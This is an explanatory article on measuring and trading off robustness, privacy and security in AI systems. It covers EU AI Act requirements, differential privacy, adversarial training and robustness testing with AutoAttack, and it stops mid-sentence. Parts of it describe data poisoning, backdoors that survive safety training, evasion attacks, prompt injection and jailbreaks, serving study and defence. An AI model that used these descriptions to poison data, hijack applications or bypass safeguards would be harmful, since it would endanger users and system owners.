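# Security, Privacy and Robustness in AI Systems: How They Are Measured and How They Trade Off

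## The three properties and the attacks they guard against

Robustness, privacy and security matter once someone has a reason to attack an AI system. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct or permitted outputs when someone manipulates its inputs, or when the inputs differ from its training data. Privacy means that the system does not reveal its training records or its users' data. Security means protecting the data, model, code and running service against tampering, theft and takeover.

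A hospital might train a model to tell harmless moles from melanomas in photographs. The model lacks robustness if a dishonest clinic can retouch a picture of a harmless mole, too slightly for a doctor to notice, so that the model labels it a melanoma and an insurer pays for the surgery. It lacks privacy if an employer who has an applicant's photograph can learn from the model's answers that the applicant was one of the patients. It lacks security if a supplier can slip mislabelled pictures into the training set, or if a competitor can copy the finished model through its web interface. Engineers begin any test of these properties with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

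### How a model learns

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class; the highest of these is the model's confidence. For each labelled training example the computer works out a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right class, which comes to 0.11 when that probability is 90% and to 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope:

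θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L the average loss over a small batch of examples, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Repeating this procedure many thousands of times on random batches is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, measures overfitting as the gap between the average loss on new data and on training data. Memorization concerns a single record. To measure it, one trains the model with and without the record and compares the probability that the model labels that record correctly. A difference close to 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it was in the training set. Outliers and mislabelled records are especially likely to be memorized. Duddu and colleagues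 point out that generative models can overfit very little on average and still reproduce particular training records word for word. A small gap between training and test performance therefore does not prove that a model won't reveal its training records.

A language model learns from text in the same way. The input is the text so far, the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Further stages of training follow. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as its example. InstructGPT's developers pre-trained a model on a large amount of raw internet text and fine-tuned it on a small set of exemplary answers. They then trained a second model to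 predict which answers people prefer, and used its scores as the reward in a last round of training. Developers rely on the stages after pre-training to curb harmful outputs, and attackers try to undo the effects of those stages.

### From raw data to a running service

An AI system goes through data collection, training, deployment and everyday use. Training often builds on code and models that others supply. Different organisations often handle different stages, so no single party sees the whole process.

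**Data collection.** In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful examples in the training data to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, a hidden trigger such as a small sticker in a picture or an odd phrase in a prompt sets off behaviour that the attacker chose, while the model otherwise behaves normally. Models that learn from internet text are exposed because their builders cannot inspect all of it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that when publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Documented incidents mostly concern systems that keep learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversations, and spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to mistrain its filter.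 Poisoning violates security, though its effect may be wrong answers.

**Supply chain.** Developers also download pre-trained models, libraries and plug-ins, which their suppliers can alter. Researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models that survived fine-tuning by the user, and other backdoors that survived additional safety training. An attacker who controls the training code can do damage even when the data is clean. One published attack lowers a model's performance on selected classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates to a server, so a dishonest participant can send a doctored update. These attacks also violate security.

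**Evasion** attacks target a model in use. They rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss. As Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) explain in *Security and Privacy of AI*, an attacker can use the same mathematics to raise the loss, by taking its gradient with respect to the input and changing the input accordingly. This requires a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who can only send queries, can estimate the gradient from the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also craft the example on a substitute model, since such examples often fool the target model too.

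Evasion violates robustness, and most research on it limits the attacker to a perturbation of size r, measured for instance as the largest change to any pixel. That limit suits photographs better than other material. Disguised malware may differ greatly from the original, as long as it still runs and does harm. Real attackers don't keep to small changes either. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. A model trained to resist small pixel changes may have no defence against edits like these, such as a cropped logo.

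**Prompt injection** attacks a language model application while it is in use. These applications put the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into one stretch of text, with no separate channel for commands. In a direct attack, the user types instructions that override the developer's. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce output its developer tried to prevent. In an indirect attack, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the application later reads for a user. The result is a failure of robustness if the model gives a forbidden answer, of privacy if it leaks a mailbox, and of security if an agent runs the attacker's commands.

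Some attackers query a model in use and study its answers without changing its behaviour. Two such attacks, membership inference and training data extraction, violate privacy. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the record and classifies it as a member if the loss is below a fixed threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. This works because of overfitting. Membership alone can be sensitive, as in a study of patients with a rare disease, although Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that regulators could use the same technique to support a suspicion that a model was unlawfully trained on personal data. Training data extraction recovers the content itself. Attackers who supply the opening of a memorized passage may get the model to continue it, and the more they already know, the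 more they can extract.

In model extraction, the attacker also uses queries, sending many inputs, collecting the answers and training a copy of the model on the pairs. This violates security because it steals a valuable product from the owner. The attacker can also use the copy to prepare white-box attacks.

### Two defences written out

Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion. It replaces the ordinary training objective, the average loss on the examples as they stand, with the average loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker could produce:

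min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of ℓ(f(x + v; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, v the perturbation, f the model and ℓ the loss on one example. (Most papers write δ for the perturbation, but δ has another meaning in privacy.) The attacker's problem is the inner maximization, and the trainer's is the outer minimization. Each training step alters the examples in the current batch by moving them a few times up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, never further than r from the original. It then updates the weights using the altered examples and their correct labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at each step for a deep network, so the model becomes robust to perturbations like those the search finds, with no proof that the search would find the worst one. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size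 alters the output on a given input. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

For privacy the central idea is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probabilities of what an algorithm outputs. Let M be a randomised algorithm, for example a training procedure that outputs a model, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

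Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller value means a stricter guarantee.

The formula also limits membership inference. Let S contain every model for which a given attack outputs "member". The left side is the attack's true positive rate, the share of real members that it flags, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The release of the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million, so the inequality alone rules out almost nothing. Practitioners choose such large values of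 ε because smaller ones reduce accuracy, and the actual leakage may well be far below the bound.

The usual way to train with DP is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. The data affect the weights only through the gradients, so the algorithm limits each record's influence there. It would be hard to work out how much one record can change the final weights, and therefore how much noise would mask that change. One update runs as follows.

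1. Draw a random batch, in which each record appears with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each record i in the batch. (Ordinary SGD needs only their average.)
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C: gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size to get the noisy gradient g̃.
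5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η · g̃.

No record can change the sum in step 4 by more than C, and noise proportional to C obscures a change of that size. Each update uses some of the privacy budget, and a separate calculation gives the total used from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps. Clipping and noise reduce accuracy, and the loss can be larger for classes that are rare in the data.

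DP protects only individual records. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, and it does not hide facts about a population. If a model learns that a visible trait is associated with a disease, anyone can apply that knowledge to a person who was never in the dataset. DP also differs from cryptographic protections such as secure aggregation, a protocol for federated learning that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call this confidentiality rather than privacy, because it does not limit what the finished model reveals.

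### Where reviews draw the lines

The boundaries between the properties are conventions, and different papers draw them differently. Duddu and colleagues sort risks into security, privacy and fairness. They count evasion, poisoning and theft as security risks and have no separate category for robustness. Vassilev and colleagues start from the classic goals of computer security: integrity (the system does what it should), availability (it is there when needed) and privacy. For generative models they add misuse, meaning attacks that get around the owner's restrictions.

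| Attack | Property violated | Vassilev and colleagues | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning and backdoors | Security | Mainly integrity or availability | Security |
| Tampering in the supply chain | Security | A category of its own | No separate entry |
| Evasion | Robustness | Integrity | Security |
| Prompt injection | Depends on the outcome | Any of the four | No separate entry |
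| Membership inference | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Security | Privacy | Security |

The classification of model extraction varies the most. The NIST taxonomy puts it under privacy because the owner's information leaks, and Cavallaro and De Cristofaro also put it there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025) places adversarial examples under robustness, with noisy and unfamiliar data, and covers privacy and security in a joint chapter. *Trustworthy machine learning in the context of security and privacy* (Upreti, Lind and colleagues, 2024) lists robustness alongside the other two properties but discusses adversarial attacks under security. Vassilev and colleagues also use "robustness" more broadly, for the ability to withstand both security and privacy attacks. A claim that a system is "robust" or "secure" therefore means little until the reader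 knows which attacks its makers tried.

Part of this disorder has historical causes. Work on evasion began with spam. In 2004 two groups of researchers showed that altered messages could evade the simple filters of the time, and in 2013 two other groups independently used gradients to fool more complex models, including neural networks. Privacy research came from statistics and databases. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that published aggregate figures can reveal individual records, and results like theirs led to the definition of differential privacy. Nils Homer and colleagues showed that aggregate figures can also reveal whether a person is in a pool of genomic data. Reza Shokri and colleagues later applied this kind of attack, called membership inference, to commercial machine-learning services. By then each field had its own measures of success, and researchers in one had little reason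 to run the other's tests.

Han and colleagues still speak of "commonly isolated research problems" in 2025, and Upreti and colleagues complain that few studies examine the trade-offs between the properties. Reviewers moved towards a joint treatment because of evidence that the properties interact, above all the finding that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Duddu and colleagues wrote their survey so that practitioners could foresee such side effects before deployment.

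## Turning legal and standards wording into testable requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software and diagnostic tools, to protect those systems against faults, attacks and leaks. US and European authorities have published guidance with similar aims. These texts name the properties a system should have but give almost no metrics or pass marks, so a team testing a system must first write its own testable requirements.

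### What the law and the guidance demand

The main provision is Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attackers and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks".

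The Act uses "robustness" mainly to mean resilience to accidental failures. It treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, so they do not appear in the paragraph on robustness. Article 15 addresses privacy only through the phrase "confidentiality attacks", though recital 76, one of the Act's explanatory passages, gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

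Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set themselves in advance.

Article 55 applies to the largest general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing, and must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention leakage of training data.

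In the United States, NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides organisations' work into four functions: govern, map (describe the context and its risks), measure and manage. It lists security and privacy as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI and includes robustness under "valid and reliable". Organisations using the framework should evaluate and document all three, but NIST lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

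In NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues are more explicit about conflicts between the properties, warning that it may be impossible to maximise them all at once. For example, a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to resist attacks poorly. Each organisation has to decide which property to prioritise, and a requirement that mentions only one property leaves that decision unstated.

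The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, comes closest to describing a test. Its Opinion 28/2024 explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case data protection law does not apply to the model itself. Two likelihoods must be "insignificant": that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and may ask how well the model withstood membership inference, data extraction and similar attacks. The Board specifies an attacker and a set of attacks, but gives no figure for "insignificant".

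### Application dates and missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. If a type of high-risk system is on the market before its date, it must comply only when its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

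A mole classifier sold for diagnosis is one of the regulated products. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explains that most diagnostic imaging software needs an independent assessment under the EU's medical device rules, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act too. Industry associations wanted only the device rules to apply. Lawmakers refused but told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent product rules may replace individual AI Act duties. Makers of many other products can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but that act excludes medical devices.

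Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft that passes the public enquiry and address comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain known faults. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for a more open drafting process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

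So far the work has produced one harmonised standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. The standard does not specify how robust a company's classifier has to be.

The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, may help more. CEN's *prEN 18282* page lists its public enquiry as running from 15 May to 14 July 2026. The abstract in the German catalogue (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry) mentions "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. These could come close to a pass mark if they remain in the final text.

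The draft on accuracy and robustness is harder to track. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists it as part 2 of prEN 18229 in *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* and closed its comment period in January 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry has a newer draft with the same number and title, but its abstract is about transparency. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité uses the number for a standard on transparency. Anyone who cites this draft in a contract should check its contents as well as its number.

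Other standards bodies have finished more. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes EN 304 223, a baseline security standard that the European telecommunications body ETSI published in January 2026. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the industry association techUK, noted that ETSI was still developing the companion document for assessing conformity. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to prove robustness properties of neural networks with formal methods, but neither sets how robust a given product must be.

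Compliance checklists turn legal wording into yes-or-no questions. One check in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* is that robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A system could pass this check even if it failed every robustness test, because the check covers only whether the reports exist, not their results.

### From a phrase to a requirement

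A requirement is testable if two competent testers, working separately, would agree on whether a system meets it. Making a phrase like "resilient against adversarial examples" testable takes five decisions, all made before testing begins.

1. Name the asset, meaning the thing that an attack would damage or expose. "Patient data" is too broad. The asset could be the photographs themselves, or the mere fact that a person was a patient, and different attacks threaten each.

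2. Write the threat model. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe attackers by how much they know about the model, whether they act during training or once the model is in use, and whether they only observe or also interfere. The attacker's goal and budget belong here too, as does what the attacker can change in practice. Someone who can edit an image file has far more freedom than someone who can only draw on the skin before a nurse takes the picture.

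3. Choose a metric that measures this attacker's success against this asset. It should follow the worst that the attacker can do, within the limits of the threat model.

4. Set the threshold, working backwards from the harm. How many successful attacks could the organisation absorb, given the other safeguards around the model? The requirement should also fix the size of the test, because a small sample proves little. If 87% of 1,000 test images survive an attack, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share is just above 85% or higher. If 87 of 100 survive, the same calculation supports only about 80%.

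5. State the accuracy and cost that the system must keep. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show why with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can change its output, so it earns a perfect robustness certificate, and it is useless.

The last point applies to privacy as well. Suppose 95% of a hospital's test pictures show harmless moles. A model that always answers "harmless" is right 95% of the time under any attack, and its answers reveal nothing about the patients it learned from, but it misses every melanoma. An overall accuracy figure would not show this failure, so the requirement has to set a minimum accuracy for each class.

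### Three requirements for a mole classifier

The table applies the procedure to the hospital model from the previous section. The numbers are invented; a real hospital would set its own with its doctors, lawyers and insurers.

| | Robustness | Privacy | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in Article 15 | Adversarial examples | Confidentiality attacks | Data poisoning |
| Asset | The correct verdict on a harmless mole | The fact that a person's pictures were in the training set | The training set and the verdicts that depend on it |
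| Attacker | A clinic that wants payment for needless surgery | An employer who holds an applicant's photograph | A supplier of 1% of the training pictures who wants to sabotage the hospital |
| Knowledge and means | Knows the weights; may change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees | Sees the model's confidence; can train similar models on other pictures | Knows the training code; can add a small mark and false labels to its own pictures |
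| Metric | Share of harmless moles still labelled harmless after the most damaging change found for each picture | True positive rate of the best attack at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Extra share of marked melanomas missed, compared with a model trained on clean data |
| Threshold | At least 85% | At most 0.3% | At most 2 percentage points |

The same conditions apply to all three. The model must correctly identify at least 90% of melanomas and at least 90% of harmless moles in unaltered pictures. It must return a result within two seconds, and training it may cost at most ten times as much as ordinary training.

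The robustness requirement assumes that the clinic has the model's weights. A real clinic would not, but it could prepare its pictures on a substitute model, and the weights might leak one day. The threshold lets up to 15% of the forged pictures through. That is tolerable only if a doctor examines each patient before surgery; otherwise, the hospital would need a stricter threshold. The opposite fraud, in which someone disguises a melanoma to buy life insurance, endangers a patient and should have a separate requirement.

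For privacy, an attacker who guesses at random flags members and non-members equally often, so a false positive rate of 0.1% brings a true positive rate of 0.1%. The requirement allows the employer a true positive rate three times as high. A differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 and a negligible δ would prove that the requirement is met without running any attacks, because it caps the true positive rate at 0.27%. Without such a guarantee, the tester has to run attacks on many pictures, because 10,000 non-members yield only ten false positives at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

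The asset should be defined as everything from one patient, and both the guarantee and the test should treat it as a single record. A patient may have contributed five photographs, and a guarantee that covers one photograph at a time gives that patient weaker protection. Passing the test would still not establish that the model is anonymous in the Data Protection Board's sense, because the Board also expects developers to consider extraction and other attacks.

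The security requirement needs a different kind of test, in which the tester plants pictures in the training data, repeats the training and screening procedure, and compares the resulting model with one trained on clean data. Examining the finished model is not enough, because nobody knows whether its training data contain planted pictures. The requirement does not cover a competitor who copies the model through its web interface, so a complete list would include at least one more security requirement.

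A single model, trained with a single procedure, must meet all of these conditions. A supplier who presents a robust version, a private version and an accurate version has not shown that any of them is fit for sale. If no candidate meets every condition, the hospital must choose among candidates that each fail at least one, which is a separate decision from writing the requirements.

### How requirements go wrong

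The most common fault is to leave out the attacker. A requirement such as "The classifier shall be robust to manipulated images" allows a supplier to add random noise to some images, find that the labels don't change, and report success. Even a mathematical proof of robustness depends on the threat model. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates, which cover pixel changes only up to a set size, are unlikely to cover rotations, and that the certified label may have been wrong from the start.

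Averaging results across attacks can also understate what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a tester runs three attacks and each fools the model on a different tenth of the pictures. Average accuracy under attack is 90%, but an attacker who can try all three will succeed on 30% of the pictures, so robust accuracy is 70%.

The effect is worse for privacy. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 patients, and an attack identifies 50 of them with certainty but guesses at random for everyone else. An employer could use it to discover those 50 people's medical history. Yet on equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's overall accuracy is about 50.1%, which is close to chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate is about 0.6%, twice the limit in the table.

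The third fault is to set the threshold after seeing the result. A team that measures 78% can find reasons why 75% is enough. It can also keep the 85% threshold but shrink the permitted pixel change from four brightness levels to two, which makes the model look better without changing it. Article 9 rules this out for high-risk systems by requiring metrics and thresholds to be defined in advance. A team can guard against this fault by dating and signing the requirement before the test and keeping the test pictures away from the developers. If a change is justified, for instance because researchers have published a stronger attack, the team should record the reason and retest every candidate under the new terms, including those that had already passed.

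## Measuring robustness to manipulated inputs

A robustness test is a search for the most damaging input within the attacker's limits. Nobody can try every possible change to a photograph, so testers run several attack algorithms and count the photographs on which every attack fails. This count is an upper bound on robustness because a better attack may succeed where these failed, so testing with weak attacks makes a model look more robust than it is.

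### Running the search

The tester first fixes a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and the maximum perturbation size r. A robustness score can't be interpreted without both. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, written 8/255, lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot.

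The standard search algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which adversarial training also uses to alter its examples. It starts from the original image, or from a random point within r of it, and repeats one update:

x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′; θ), y)) )

Here x′ is the altered image, y the correct label and α the step size. The gradient ∇ gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value. Taking only its sign moves every pixel by exactly α, up where a higher value would raise the loss and down where it would lower it. Proj returns any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value. With r = 4 and α = 1, a pixel of brightness 120 whose slope stays positive moves to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and then stays there because Proj undoes every further step. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.)

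PGD can fail simply because it is poorly tuned. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its results depend heavily on the step size. The loss also tends to stop rising after a few iterations, so running many steps doesn't prove that an attack was strong. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2r, then halves it whenever progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. Repeating the search from new random starting points can also often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

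### AutoAttack and the count

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. When they ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

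An image counts as robust only if the model labels the clean version correctly and every attack on it fails. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and the model labels 870 correctly when they are clean. Of these, 520 survive attack A, 500 survive attack B and 466 survive both, so robust accuracy is 46.6%. Reporting only the stronger attack, B, would give 50.0%, because it would miss the 34 images that only A breaks. Dividing 466 by 870 would give 53.6%, which is the share of correctly labeled images that survive both attacks and leaves out the model's errors on clean images.

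AutoAttack covers only changes within a norm bound. Under the hospital's requirement for its mole classifier, the clinic may also rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees in either direction, so the tester has to add rotations to the test. A simple way is to rotate each picture in steps of one degree, run the pixel attacks at each of the 21 angles, and count the picture as robust only if every attack fails at every angle. This takes 21 times as much computation, and an attack might still succeed at an angle between two steps.

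### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the model provides no useful gradient, even though adversarial examples exist near the input. One model that Croce and Hein tested classified 93.52% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss. When they switched to their alternative loss, its accuracy fell to zero.

Rounding alone can make PGD fail and make a model look more robust than it is. The usual loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the right class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the model's class scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision. On one model with this fault, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack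 package cut it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein's alternative loss uses ratios of score differences, so the scale of the scores does not affect it.

Other causes include steps in the model's function, random components and filters that process the image before the model sees it. Training with differential privacy can also mask gradients. A tester should suspect masking if:

- a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack beats PGD, although PGD has the advantage of knowing the weights;
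- random changes find adversarial examples that PGD missed;
- accuracy stays well above zero when r is so large that the attacker could erase the picture;
- the loss jumps up and down during the search instead of rising;
- more steps or restarts keep lowering the accuracy.

The third check takes little effort, and a tester can extend it by plotting accuracy against r. Accuracy should fall to zero as r increases. In one case that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the defence's own paper reported that attacks with r = 25/255 had failed to bring accuracy to zero, a sign that the evaluation might be flawed.

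### Adaptive attacks

None of these checks can prove that the search was good enough, so the tester also designs an attack for the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines such an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers change the defence afterwards, the old result no longer counts.

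Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 how hard it is to test defences well. They chose thirteen defences from recent papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the papers included some form of adaptive test. The team still broke every defence using existing techniques, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. All the defence authors who replied to the team agreed that the attacks worked.

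One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the loss jump, so PGD's gradients were misleading. The paper proposing the defence claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope of the loss around each image by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training.

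Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each input and checking whether the model's scores shifted more than usual. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. The team testing the defence altered images until their scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none after the team also accounted for the added noise. The defence relied on quirks of existing attacks that a new attack could avoid.

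The team's method is easy to copy, though slow. They read the paper and the code, wrote down why the existing attacks might have failed, and identified the components the defence depended on. They then wrote a loss whose maximum would be a successful attack, tried the simplest search first, and revised the loss after each failure. Attacks prepared on a substitute model are a poor replacement for this method because they usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

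### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, runs AutoAttack on every entry and lowers an entry's score when someone finds a better attack. Its maintainers argue in the FAQ that adaptive tests take too long and cannot be standardised, so they restrict entries instead, for example by excluding models with random components. The table shows selected entries as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

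| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry: adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Similar model with the MeanSparse filter (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS, a mix of a robust and an ordinary classifier (2024) | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Model with a neural ODE block (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
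| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training has improved much since 2018. The table also shows why AutoAttack is a minimum test and not a complete one. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but its score fell 2 points under an attack that computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the filter. The model with the neural ODE block scored 7 points lower on attack images that its testers had prepared on the model it was built from, since transferred attacks can be strong when the two models are nearly identical. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

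A score of 100% may not be the right target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which describes the top entry, projects that even with more data and computing power, there will be some attacked images that no model labels correctly. People also misread many of the images that the paper's best model got wrong, so some changes within 8/255 evidently alter what the picture shows. A hospital can guard against this by showing attacked pictures to doctors before choosing r. If the doctors no longer agree that a mole is harmless, r is too large.

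*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench entries with ordinary models to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. For the 41 CIFAR-10 entries matched to a published figure for exactly the same architecture, the robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the average loss was 8.5 points across 30 models. These 30 models averaged 46.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at r = 4/255, the same pixel limit as in the hospital's requirement. A mole classifier has only two classes, so the hospital can't predict its own score from these figures, but it should not expect to reach 85% easily.

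### Certification by randomized smoothing

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting the images that the model labels correctly and for which a proof covers every change up to r. True robust accuracy lies between this certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the two figures are 32.24% and 32.64%, so further attacks could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Certification has done much better on simple images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% for a model that scored 93.96% under AutoAttack.

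*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) distinguishes defences that train on the adversarial examples an attack finds from those that train on a proven worst case. Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain such a proof. It calculates the range of values each part of the network can take when the input changes by at most r. The method requires special training, and its memory use grows with the model.

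Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It turns the model into a vote:

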